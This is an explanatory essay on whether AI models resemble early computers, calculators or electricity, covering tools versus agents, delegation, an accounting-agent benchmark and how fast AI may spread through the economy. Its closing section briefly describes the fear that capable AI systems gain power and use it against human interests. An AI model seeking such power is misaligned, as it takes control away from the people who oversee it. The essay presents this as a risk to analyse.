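# Are today's AI models like early computers? Tools, agents and the lessons of past general-purpose technologies

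## What is being compared: calculators, computers, tools and agents

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on a comparison with an earlier machine. Some people compare today's AI models to the first electronic computers, others to the pocket calculator, the electric motor or the steam engine. The choice matters because these machines had very different histories. Calculators still do little besides arithmetic, while people have kept finding new uses for computers for some eighty years. Electricity transformed factories, but only decades after it first reached them. People who disagree about where AI is heading often disagree about which of these it resembles, and writers use words such as "tool", "agent" and "general-purpose" in different senses.

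### One job done four ways

To close a small law firm's books for December, somebody has to check, among other things, the costs the firm has paid on behalf of clients, such as court fees. Clients will repay that money, so the firm records it as an asset, while costs like photocopying are ordinary expenses. Each cost has to be in the right category, and the ledger of client costs has to match the general ledger.

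With a calculator, the bookkeeper finds the figures, decides which to add together, keys them in and writes down the result, while the machine does the arithmetic.

A stored-program computer holds its instructions in memory, so people can give it a new job without rewiring it. To compare two sets of accounts, for example, a programmer writes the steps once: match the entries by client and date, total each side, and print the differences. The computer can then run those steps every month, and a minute later it can run the payroll or lay out a letter. But it runs only the steps that somebody has written. If a court fee is entered under a description the programmer did not foresee, the program will not catch the mistake.

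A chatbot is a language model that people use through a text box. A language model is a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers, arranged in layers) trained on huge amounts of text. It produces text and, when connected to other software, can also take actions. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) describes the core training task as predicting the next item in a sequence, and notes that the resulting models do many jobs for which nobody explicitly trained them. So the bookkeeper can paste in two columns of entries and ask, in plain English, which ones look wrong, without anyone having written a rule for odd descriptions. The bookkeeper reads the reply, decides whether to believe it, asks the next question and makes the correction.

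An agent is a system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps itself, often by using other software. The December check is a sample task for agents from *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, a public leaderboard from Mercor, a company that builds tests and training data for AI. The agent gets a short request and 90 files from an invented Philadelphia law firm. It must choose which files to read and what method to use.

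*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that leaderboard, describes a simple loop. A program sends the request to the language model. The model replies with some reasoning and a call to one of 91 software functions, which open spreadsheets, run code or post entries in the accounting system. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the record so far and sends the full record back to the model. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit of 500 steps or 5 million tokens (fragments of words).

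Of the nine models that Benchek and colleagues tested, the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' grading criteria on average. Given eight attempts at each task, no model produced a fully correct answer even once on more than 21.5% of the tasks, or all eight times on more than 2.6%. The top score on Mercor's leaderboard has since risen to 71.5% of criteria, though on a set of 100 tasks rather than the paper's 160, and the best models still complete only a small share of tasks fully on the first try. A firm can now give this job to a model, but someone should check the results.

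### Tools, agents and delegation

For these comparisons, a tool is something that acts only as a person operates it, step by step. The calculator is clearly a tool, and so is the chatbot when a bookkeeper uses it as described above. The programmed computer is a slightly awkward case because it runs through millions of steps with nobody watching, but it still counts as a tool because a person chose the procedure beforehand.

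Delegation means handing over a whole task and judging the result, without directing each step. The accounting test measures this, since the grader (itself a language model) receives the request, the criterion and the final answer, but not the log of steps. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses a stricter definition, in which delegation also transfers authority and responsibility, and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. The paper also excludes jobs that a routine inside an ordinary program could handle, which is a good reason not to call a payroll run delegation.

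The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* defines delegation as a principal permitting another party to act on its behalf, and distinguishes the capacity to act from permission to act. An agent with access to the ledger can post a correction, but the firm must still decide whether to let it. That decision will depend on factors that have little to do with the model's intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues list several, including how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. Drafting an email is safer to delegate than executing a trade.

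The same language model can be used in a chatbot or an agent, depending on the software around it, which engineers call the harness, and the access and instructions that people give it. So it makes little sense to call a language model a tool or an agent without knowing the set-up. There are also steps between the two. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* reports a five-level scale of autonomy, from tool (fully in human control) through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent (fully autonomous). Most systems now sold as agents would fall short of the top level. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a looser definition that fits them better, since it requires only "a degree of autonomy" in pursuing specific goals.

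Engineers also use "tool" for anything an agent can call, such as the 91 functions in the accounting test. Using tools in this sense does not make an agent a tool.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists bring a different word to the argument. A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these three marks in the 1990s, and Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, measured electricity and computing against them with American data. An example of each:

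- Wide use: electric motors spread through printing, textiles, food processing and the rest of American manufacturing at much the same time.
- Continued improvement: the price of computing fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had.
- Further inventions: cheap microchips made video games possible, and games spurred the development of graphics processors, which other industries now use for heavy computation. This example comes from Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*.

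Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have all three characteristics of a general-purpose technology to some degree, so the category has no clear boundary, and critics dispute whether it is a sound one. AI has a reasonable claim to belong in it. Klinger and colleagues tested deep learning, the family of methods that includes language models, and found that it had grown rapidly, spread into new fields and had an impact in them. Their evidence came from research papers, though, and a method can spread through the computer science literature in five years but take far longer to spread through law firms.

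*Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, a blog post by joiningdots, observes that "general" is ambiguous here. Electricity is general because people apply it in many settings. "Artificial general intelligence" refers to a machine whose own abilities match human cognition across domains. A stored-program computer is general in a third sense, because it can carry out any procedure that someone can write down for it and that fits in its memory. Evidence that AI is general in one of these senses does not show that it is general in the others.

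### Three claims that one comparison can carry

Someone who says "AI is like the early computer" may mean that a language model is the same kind of machine as a computer, one device that people can use for many jobs. They may instead mean that AI is at the start of a long period of improvement in capability, meaning what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Or they may be making a claim about how fast the economy will change, which depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, homes and institutions.

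The histories of computing and electricity show that the three do not always occur together. In 1952 a mainframe computer predicted the winner of the American presidential election. It was already a general machine, and would have been one even if engineers had never built a faster computer. But it had little effect on the economy. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the computing era only from 1971, when they judge that computing had reached one percent of the typical industry. Computers then improved very quickly, yet computing spread through American business more slowly than electricity had, and productivity growth (the growth of output per hour worked) slowed more in the computing era than in the electrical one.

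An electric motor turns a shaft and can't be reprogrammed for other kinds of work, and the price of electricity fell far more slowly than the price of computing later did. American manufacturing still switched to electricity in about 35 years. Someone who expected the more general, faster-improving machine to change the economy more quickly would have wrongly picked computers over electricity.

### How an argument from analogy works

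The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the standard form of an argument by analogy. An old case and a new case share certain known features, and the old case has some further feature, so the new case probably, or at least plausibly, has it too.

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy that other planets might have life. He noted that, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and rotate on an axis, and some have moons. These similarities were real, but Reid had no reason to think that moons and rotation have much to do with producing life, so a longer list of similarities would hardly have helped him.

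For the philosopher Mary Hesse, the missing piece is a causal link, in the old case, between the shared features and the further feature. Paul Bartha, also a philosopher, is more permissive. He requires a clear connection in the old case, causal or otherwise, and no critical difference that would stop it from holding in the new one. Surface resemblance counts for little on this account. The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, likewise defines an analogy by shared relations, whether or not the things compared look alike. The lack of surface resemblance between a language model and a dynamo is therefore no objection to comparing AI with electricity.

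Hesse's rule is probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and smell. He inferred that pointed metal rods, which attract this fluid, would also attract lightning. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. But Franklin could call for a quick test ("Let the experiment be made"). People who forecast the next thirty years of AI have no such test, so they need a causal link more than he did.

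A current argument illustrates the two tests. The economist Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, notes that the largest gains from electrification came in the industries that used electricity rather than the one that sold it, and suggests that AI can follow a similar path. The shared feature is that both are infrastructure on which other work depends. The connecting reason is that the gains came where people reorganised production around electricity. Klinger and colleagues recount that American factories began to benefit only when they reorganised their layout around small electric motors, decades after electricity arrived. Such a reorganisation is a complementary innovation, a further change that a technology needs before it brings benefits.

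Zeytoon-Nejad describes AI as a form of "synthetic labor" that substitutes for mental work, which may be a critical difference from earlier technologies. An electric motor could not redesign the factory floor, but an agent might do part of the equivalent job in an office, such as rewriting the procedures and moving the records. This difference barely affects the argument about where the gains will arise, since they could still come mostly in the industries that use AI, but it casts doubt on any inference about how long the gains will take. The comparison therefore needs to be judged separately for each claim it is used to support.

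### Reference classes and the four views

An analogy relies on one past case and an explanation of why it turned out as it did. Forecasters also use a method that needs more cases and less explanation. They choose a set of past cases, called a reference class, and take their starting odds from it. To estimate whether a new restaurant will last five years, a forecaster starts with the share of earlier restaurants that did, then adjusts for what is special about this one.

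The difficulty is choosing which class of cases to use for comparison. Suppose the law firm's partners want to guess how much of the December check Claude Fable 5 would get right. In the test by Benchek and colleagues, it met 56.4% of the criteria across all 160 tasks and 59.4% on the 61 tasks that involved reconciling accounts. The narrower class is closer to the job but has fewer cases. Here the choice changes the estimate by only three points, which matters little. For AI as a whole, the choice can determine the forecast in advance. If AI belongs with steam, electricity, internal combustion and computing, there are four cases, and the starting guess is that its economic effects will take decades. Classing it with office software or new sources of labour gives a different starting guess.

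These comparisons have produced four views. The first is that language models are an early kind of computer, general-purpose machines that are still clumsy and whose uses are mostly undiscovered. The second is that AI is a tool whose effects will spread over decades, because firms and institutions take that long to reorganise around it. The third is that the comparison fails for agents, because a machine that can take on a whole task does work that people still had to do with earlier machines. The fourth is that we can't use history to forecast how far AI will go. Some of these views are compatible. A person can believe both that language models are early computers and that the economy will need decades to absorb them, roughly as it did with computers.

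## The view that language models are an early kind of computer

In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk to students in San Francisco in June 2025, Andrej Karpathy said that a language model is a new kind of computer. He said that people program it in English and that it is about as developed as ordinary computers were in the 1960s. Karpathy helped found OpenAI and then ran AI at Tesla, so he has worked on both the older neural networks, each built for a single task, and the newer ones.

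### Prompts as programs

Karpathy says that for about seventy years people made software in one basic way, by writing instructions for a computer to carry out. He calls this Software 1.0. In Software 2.0, engineers instead collect examples of right answers, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network produces those answers itself. He watched Software 2.0 replace Software 1.0 at Tesla, where the driver-assistance system began as a large body of ordinary code with some neural networks for recognising images. As the networks improved, they took over jobs such as combining the views from several cameras, and the engineers deleted the old code.

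Each of these networks did only one task, though. Karpathy compares them to "fixed function computers". AlexNet, for example, takes in a picture and outputs a category. To translate a sentence, someone would have had to gather new examples and train a different network.

A language model does different jobs depending on the text it receives, called the prompt. Karpathy treats the prompt as a program and calls this kind of programming Software 3.0. To sort customer reviews into positive and negative, a programmer can write code that, for example, counts words like "awful", or an engineer can train a network on thousands of labelled reviews. Somebody using a language model can instead show it a few labelled reviews and ask it to label the next one. If the reviews then have to be sorted by department, the programmer and the engineer must start almost from scratch, while the person using the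 language model rewrites a few lines of English.

People can change a language model's job without retraining it, just as they can change a stored-program computer's job without rewiring it. This similarity is the core of the analogy, which is good but limited.

### Processor, memory and time-sharing

Karpathy thinks a language model is most like a computer's operating system, though he also sees similarities to electricity and chip factories. AI companies spend heavily on training, as a utility does on its grid, and then charge by the token, as a utility charges by the kilowatt-hour. When several leading models went down shortly before the talk, he thought of it as an "intelligence brownout". Chip factories are similar in that they cost a lot to build and depend on closely held research. He prefers the operating system comparison because electricity is a simple commodity, while a language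 model is at the centre of a growing collection of other software.

In the detailed version of the comparison, the model corresponds to the processor. The context window, the text a model can take in at one time, corresponds to working memory, since it holds the request, any documents the user has supplied and the results so far. Applications run on top of the model. Cursor, a code editor built around language models, lets its users switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, much as other programs run on Windows, Mac or Linux. The market also resembles the one for operating systems, with a few closed products and an open alternative.

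Karpathy's comparison is loose. Within a few minutes he calls the language model a computer, a processor and an operating system, which are different things in an ordinary machine, but little in his argument depends on which one is right.

Karpathy compares today's language models to the computers of the 1960s because both are expensive and shared. A computer then was too expensive for one person, so many people used the same one from separate terminals, an arrangement called time-sharing. Language models are expensive to run today, so they sit in data centres, people connect to them over a network, and the operator processes many requests together. Typing to ChatGPT reminds Karpathy of typing commands into a terminal, and he thinks nobody has yet invented the general graphical interface for language models. He also thinks their personal-computer era has barely begun, though he notes that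 some people already run models on small desktop Macs.

### Consumers came first

Karpathy himself points out a large difference in who used each technology first. Militaries used early computers for ballistics, and ordinary people got them much later. With language models, ordinary people were asking how to boil an egg while companies and governments were still working out how to use them. One reason is that people could use ChatGPT on the computers and phones they already owned.

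Karpathy's April 2025 essay *Power to the people* gives further reasons. Models at the time had passable knowledge of almost everything but reliable expertise in very little. That is a big gain for a person who is an expert in one subject at most. A company already employs lawyers, engineers and analysts, so the models only make it somewhat better at things it could do before. Companies also have to fit the models into old software, security rules and legal duties, and an employee who trusts one invented fact might lose their job over it. Large organisations are also usually slow to change.

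He also described how consumers' head start might end. In early 2025 nobody could buy a much better model than the one everyone used; Bill Gates, he wrote, was talking to the same GPT-4o as his readers. Once money could buy better AI, large organisations would be able to outspend everyone else. A year later he described a gap of roughly this kind, so consumers may have been ahead only for the first few years. *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”*, on Simon Willison's blog, quotes him in April 2026 contrasting OpenAI's free voice mode, which gets easy questions wrong, with its most expensive coding agent, which can work for an hour and restructure an entire code base. He attributed the difference partly to AI companies concentrating on what business customers value.

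### What Karpathy added in 2026

Karpathy returned to the comparison at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia in April 2026. He published a transcript, tidied up by a language model, as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026). In it, he describes a language model as an interpreter, a program that reads instructions and carries them out as it goes. The contents of the context window are the instructions. He also explains how a network trained on text came to be programmable. The internet contains examples of a vast number of tasks, so a network that learns to predict internet text well also learns to do many of them.

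His examples had become more ambitious. One was the installer for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. A conventional installation script has to allow for every kind of machine it might run on, so it gets longer as exceptions are added. OpenClaw instead came with text to paste into an agent, which inspects the user's machine and deals with problems as they arise.

Another is MenuGen, an app Karpathy built to show diners what the dishes on a menu look like. It read the names from a photograph of the menu, generated a picture of each dish and displayed the pictures on a web page. He later saw someone give the photograph to Google's Gemini and ask it to draw the dishes onto the menu. Gemini did the whole job, and he concluded that his app "shouldn't exist".

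He is most excited by jobs that no earlier program could do, such as turning a heap of messy documents into an organised private encyclopedia. These jobs matter more to the analogy than MenuGen does, because computers became so important partly by doing jobs that nobody had thought of giving to a machine.

He then went further than he had in 2025. In the 1950s and 1960s, he said, it was unclear whether computers would resemble calculators or neural networks, and engineers took "the calculator path". Neural networks now run as software on the machines that resulted. He can imagine this arrangement reversing, with a neural network as the main system and ordinary processors handling tasks that need exact answers. He presented this as an extrapolation, said the change would come "piece by piece", and gave almost no evidence for it besides MenuGen.

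Some people who describe AI this way have a financial or professional interest in its success. Sequoia invests in AI companies, and its *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) records that one of its partners, Pat Grady, opened the same event by calling AI "a revolution in computation". Karpathy has since joined Anthropic, as Caixin's *【商圈】超级科技网红卡帕希* (2026) reported in June. The view is more credible because two well-known sceptics have described AI similarly.

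### The ladder of generality

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* to counter exaggerated claims about AI. In it, they describe the history of computing as a "ladder of generality". Each rung is a more flexible way of computing than the one below and lets people get a machine to do something new with less effort. The table lists the rungs in order, with the work each one leaves to people and the work it saves.

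| Rung | To give a machine a new task, people | They no longer have to |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: special-purpose hardware | design and build a machine for it | |
| 1. Programmable computers | set up the existing machine again, for example with switches and cables | build another machine |
| 2. Stored-program computers | write instructions and load them into memory | rewire anything |
| 3. Machine learning | collect examples and decide which features of them matter | work out the rules |
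| 4. Deep learning | collect a great many examples and train a network | pick out the features |
| 5. Pretrained models | adjust a network that somebody has already trained on general data | train from scratch |
| 6. Instruction-tuned models | ask in words | collect examples or retrain |

"Instruction-tuned" means that developers have trained the model further to follow requests. ChatGPT is on this rung.

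The ladder and Karpathy's three kinds of software overlap, but they have different implications for the future. For Karpathy, language models start the history of computing over again and are now in their equivalent of the 1960s, so the best decades are still to come. Narayanan and Kapoor put language models on the sixth rung of a ladder that people have been climbing since before the 1950s. In June 2024 they wrote on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that the general-purpose nature of language models is in this sense "not new". The sixth rung could be near the bottom of the ladder or near the top, so their view leaves open how much progress is still to come.

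They do not claim to know which. They write that an unknown number of steps remain before AI could do any economically valuable job as well as any person, and that the ladder may come to a dead end. They add that AI researchers have been "terrible" at predicting how far each rung would take them, what the next would be and when it would arrive.

Their own blog post illustrates the difficulty. In it, they suggested that the gains from making models bigger and training them on more data might already be over, and that models could improve by generating their own practice material only in exceptional fields, possibly including programming. Models have improved enormously since, but much of the improvement came in programming and mathematics, where models can practise because a computer can check their answers. By December 2025 Karpathy was calling this kind of practice the major new stage of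 training. The post was too pessimistic about overall progress but fairly accurate about where it would come from.

The ladder is encouraging but weak evidence for a long expansion. The effort needed to give a machine a new task has fallen at every step for some eighty years, through changes of method that had little in common, which is some reason to expect another step. But the authors chose the rungs in hindsight. The ladder omits expert systems, which applied thousands of hand-written rules and attracted great hopes in the 1980s. An observer in 1985, when the second rung was the latest, could easily have taken them for the third.

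### Do agents form a seventh rung?

Narayanan and Kapoor's list ends with models that follow instructions. Agents would count as a further step only if they reduce the effort of getting a new task done.

MenuGen suggests that they could. In the 2025 talk, Karpathy said that a language model had helped him get the app running on his laptop in a few hours. Putting it online, with logins and payments, took another week of following written instructions and clicking through settings pages. "Why am I doing this?" he asked. An agent that can operate those pages takes over work that a chatbot leaves to its user. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and by April he was handing agents whole jobs, such as building a feature or researching a piece of software. He also describes agents as a new layer on top of language models,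 and programs like OpenClaw, which add scheduling and a kind of persistence, as a layer on top of agents.

On the other hand, an agent is an instruction-tuned model running in a loop, and its user still asks in words, though each request covers more work than before. Some of the user's effort also moves to checking. When an agent wrote MenuGen's payment system, it matched purchases to accounts by email address. A customer might well pay with one address and log in with another, and could then have received nothing. Karpathy caught the mistake because he knew how such systems should work.

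It seems fair to count agents as a new rung for programming, where automatic tests do much of the checking, but the question is still open for work that takes nearly as long to check as to do. "Agents" might also be the wrong name for the rung, because people were running language models in loops well before December 2025. Karpathy attributes the change to better models, which stay coherent through long tasks. If a later edition of the book adds a rung, it may be for the training that produced those models.

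### A calculator for words

A more modest comparison had circulated since the spring of 2023. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) wanted to stop people from using ChatGPT as a search engine. He explained that a model can't store every fact in its training data, and noted that one small model of the time fitted into a 3.9-gigabyte file. It will still answer questions about facts it hasn't stored, and sometimes it makes things up. Willison advised people to paste in the facts and have the model work with them, for example by summarising an article, pulling out its main claims or rewriting it in another style. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also used the phrase “calculator for words” that year when he spoke to students in Tokyo about the future of homework.

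This was sensible advice for 2023, which is all Willison meant it to be, and he also published objections to it. Andy Baio pointed out that a calculator always gives the same answer to the same sum, while a language model words its reply differently each time. Anthony Bucci made the more fundamental objection that a chatbot's uses are open-ended, whereas a calculator has a well-defined set of uses and its users know what will happen when they press a key.

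This matters in the classroom. A maths teacher can allow calculators in one exam and ban them in another, because everyone knows which part of the work the calculator takes over. A student writing an essay might ask a chatbot for a synonym, an outline, a counter-argument or the whole essay, so the teacher has no fixed part of the work to base such a rule on.

Bucci's point is also Karpathy's distinction between fixed-function and programmable machines. Calculators got smaller and cheaper but kept doing sums. Willison's own essay shows that language models in 2023 could already identify when a search might help, run it and use the results in their answers, which a calculator can't do. Even then, it would have been a mistake for a forecaster to take the comparison with calculators literally and expect language models only to get cheaper at rewording text.

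### Which likenesses bear on the future

Even if language models resemble computers more than calculators, that is a reason to expect decades of expansion, as computers had, only if they share whatever drove that expansion.

Many of Karpathy's comparisons concern price and access. Companies sell language models by the token, run them in distant data centres and share each machine among many customers, who use it by typing. This is a reason to expect wider use if costs fall, and some costs are falling fast. In January 2026 Karpathy calculated that training a model to match GPT-2 cost him about $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent training GPT-2 in 2019. In June he wrote that he wanted more software as it became easier to get.

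But none of this is a reason to expect the machines to do more kinds of work. Travellers share airliners because airliners are expensive, and sixty years of sharing have not led most people to own one. Narayanan and Kapoor note that airliners did not keep getting faster either, because from the 1970s fuel use mattered more to buyers. Time-sharing gave way to personal computers because chips became cheap, and sharing a machine does not by itself make the next one cheaper. Saying that AI is in its 1960s assumes that it will go on to develop as computers did in the 1970s and 1980s.

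The period of computing that language models resemble also depends on which features are compared. A 1960s computer could keep a file overnight and give the same answer twice, and a language model on its own does neither dependably. But the model is far ahead in other respects, such as understanding a request in plain English.

Fewer of the likenesses concern what the machine can do, and the important one is that people can give it a new job by writing. The makers of a programmable machine do not need to foresee its uses, because millions of users can try things and keep what works. A better language model may also improve the results of every prompt that anyone has written for it, whereas a faster chip in a calculator only gives the same sums sooner. So there is good reason to expect people to keep finding uses for language models for years, even if the models stopped improving tomorrow.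 OpenClaw's installer and Karpathy's private encyclopedia are small examples of such uses.

It is a weaker reason to expect that the models will keep gaining new abilities, because a language model acquires abilities in a different way from a computer. When the owner of an early computer wanted it to do something new, someone wrote a program, and the main limits were the programmer's skill and the machine's speed and memory. A prompt mostly calls on what the model learned in training. (Researchers have proved that idealised models can carry out any computation if given the right prompt, but that says little about what people can get real ones to do.)

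Karpathy himself stressed this difference in 2026. He said that ordinary computers automate what people can specify, while the latest language models automate what people can verify. Their abilities are therefore uneven. The same model may refactor 100,000 lines of code and then tell someone who wants their car washed to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. He also said that GPT-4 played chess much better than its predecessor largely because someone at OpenAI had added a large amount of chess to the training data, though some people took the improvement for a general gain in intelligence. Users are "slightly at the mercy" of such decisions. If a task lies outside what the company trained for, a better prompt may not help, and the user may have to collect examples and use them to adjust the model, which belongs to the fifth rung.

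The long expansion of what language models can do therefore depends on AI companies continuing to find abilities to train and ways to train them. They have done this remarkably fast, but the evidence for that is AI's recent record, and the comparison with early computers adds little to it.

The comparison also gives no indication of how fast any of this will happen. In the 2025 talk, Karpathy based his sense of timing on self-driving cars. He had ridden in one around Palo Alto for half an hour in 2013, and it made no mistakes. He thought the problem was nearly solved, but twelve years later engineers were still working on it. So when people called 2025 the year of agents, he called it "the decade of agents" instead. That October he said that agents could not yet do the work of an employee or an intern, and that it would take about ten years to fix their shortcomings, including their inability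 to keep learning. Six months later he was comparing them to interns. He was talking mainly about programming by then, and agents still had several of the shortcomings he had listed in October, but he had been too cautious about programming at least.

In the October interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy predicted that artificial general intelligence would blend into the roughly 2% annual economic growth of the past two and a half centuries.

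## The view that AI is a tool that will spread over decades

Karpathy's forecast of steady 2% growth fits the view, popularized by Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did. They also think people can keep AI as a tool throughout. People wanted to keep computers as tools, and argued over how much work to hand to them, long before language models existed.

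### Partners and assistants

In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he needed several hours to make their figures comparable and then only a few seconds to see the answer.

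Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the searching, calculating and plotting in between, which took him far longer. He compared this arrangement to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to survive.

Licklider also noticed that instructions to computers "specify courses", meaning which steps to take and in what order, while instructions to people "specify goals", meaning what to achieve and how to know when the job is done. This is close to the distinction between a tool and an agent, and he wanted computers to move towards being given goals. People who think computers should always remain tools therefore can't easily claim him as a predecessor. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most things, and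 he saw symbiosis as a stage on the way, which might last ten years or 500.

The engineer Douglas Engelbart put more weight on the human side. His 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* attributed the ability to solve problems to a system made up of a person and their language, tools, methods and training. To show how much a single tool matters, he tied a pencil to a brick, which made writing slow and clumsy, and asked how civilisation would have developed if all pencils had been like that. He argued that a better tool changes how people organise their work as well as how fast they do it.

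By the 1990s ordinary people had computers, and the argument had turned to the practical question of what to put on the screen. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from debates the two held at two conferences that year. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended software that shows people what is there, responds at once to each action and lets them reverse it. When his team plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders as dots on a screen, some of the dots formed lines, which the team took for a bug. Clicking on them revealed drug raids, in which the police had brought in a group of people on the same day on the same charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to look for such a pattern.

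Shneiderman cared most about responsibility. He thought people who can see and predict what a program does will take responsibility for the results, whereas talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" encourages people to blame the computer for mistakes made by programmers or operators. He also warned that pilots and reactor operators switch off automatic systems they can't predict, and may do so in an emergency, when the system could have helped.

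Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, thought people would have to delegate to software agents because the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, most new users had no training, and everyone had more and more to keep track of. Her group was building a marketplace called Kasbah, where a student could tell an agent to sell a U2 album, ask $12 at first, accept no less than $9 and hold out until near the end of two months. The agent then haggled for the student. Maes said people do give up some control this way, but they also give up control when they leave a car with a mechanic, and they don't mind as long as the job gets done.

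Maes conceded that people must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. She said she had kept to jobs where mistakes did little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make an agent that was always right. Shneiderman, in turn, accepted that software could adapt itself "below the table" if the part that people used stayed predictable.

Shneiderman was wrong about where interfaces were going. He said that giving computers instructions in ordinary language had not succeeded and that pointing and clicking had survived. That was a fair summary in 1997, but chatbots have since made typed English one of the most common ways to use a computer. His worry about responsibility has held up better. If an agent posts a false entry in a law firm's ledger, the firm is still responsible for it, even if its staff understood little of what the agent was doing.

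### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor share Shneiderman's concern with control, though they are more willing to delegate, and they add a forecast. They published it in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. The word is their way of rejecting the idea that AI is something like a new species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent (far more capable than any person).

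Their forecast is based on four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations and institutions gradually adapt. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and the eventual adaptation is extreme personalisation, which presumably means software made to suit each user. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster progress at one stage does not remove the delay at the next.

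The limits on invention are the least certain. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and sidelined neural networks for decades. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But models have improved greatly since April 2025 without a change of basic design, so a shortage of new ideas may not slow progress much. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this, and wrote that their case holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

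They are more convincing about products. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, took only a few hours of playing against itself to learn to play chess better than any human. It could learn this quickly because losing a game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better driving let the cars collect better data, which improved the driving further. That took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill somebody, so developers could take only slightly more risk in each round than in the one before.

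Most office work is less dangerous than driving, but it raises similar problems. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers can't simply feed it to a model. Privacy rules may stop hospitals from pooling what they learn. Some knowledge, such as the effects of new drugs or economic policies, comes only from experiments on people, and societies will not allow anyone to run those experiments a thousand times faster.

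This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust forecasts based on test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law, which language models have plenty of, and is a poor measure of how well they can prepare a filing for a particular client. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests measure progress in methods, which people mistake for progress in products.

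People then have to change their habits. A company can release a product to everyone overnight, but users still need time to fit it into their work and to learn where it goes wrong. Institutions change even more slowly, because many people may have to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks have become obvious. The essay also cites the slow redesign of factories for electric motors.

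The four-stage chain describes well how a technology comes to matter, but it doesn't show that the process takes decades. The four delays could add up to five years or fifty. Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of decades on electricity, computers and the internet, so someone who puts AI in a different reference class can accept all four stages and still expect rapid change.

The delays also differ a lot between kinds of work. A programmer can test an agent's code within minutes and undo it if it fails, but a hospital can't test a new treatment that quickly or undo it if it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect different sectors at different times, and the gap between programming and medicine could be very wide.

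### Why spread may matter more than invention

The essay credits its picture of the chain to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that a country pulls ahead more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the industry that sells it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in much of chemistry, but in Ding's account the United States gained more from machine tools and interchangeable parts, because it had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them.

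If AI follows this pattern, a country with the best language models could fall behind one with slightly worse models and many more people who know how to apply them. Forecasters would also need to watch hospitals, law firms and schools at least as closely as AI companies. Ding's argument is about which countries benefit, though, and doesn't depend on how fast a technology spreads.

### Capability and power

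Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep AI under control while it spreads. They start by separating capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. The law firm's accounting agent, for example, has no power over the ledger until the firm lets it post entries.

The fear of losing control to AI involves two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more and more power, and the systems then use that power against human interests. Many people who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, the attempt to make a system act as its makers or users intend even when it is powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is too brittle to rely on and would rather stop AI systems from gaining that power.

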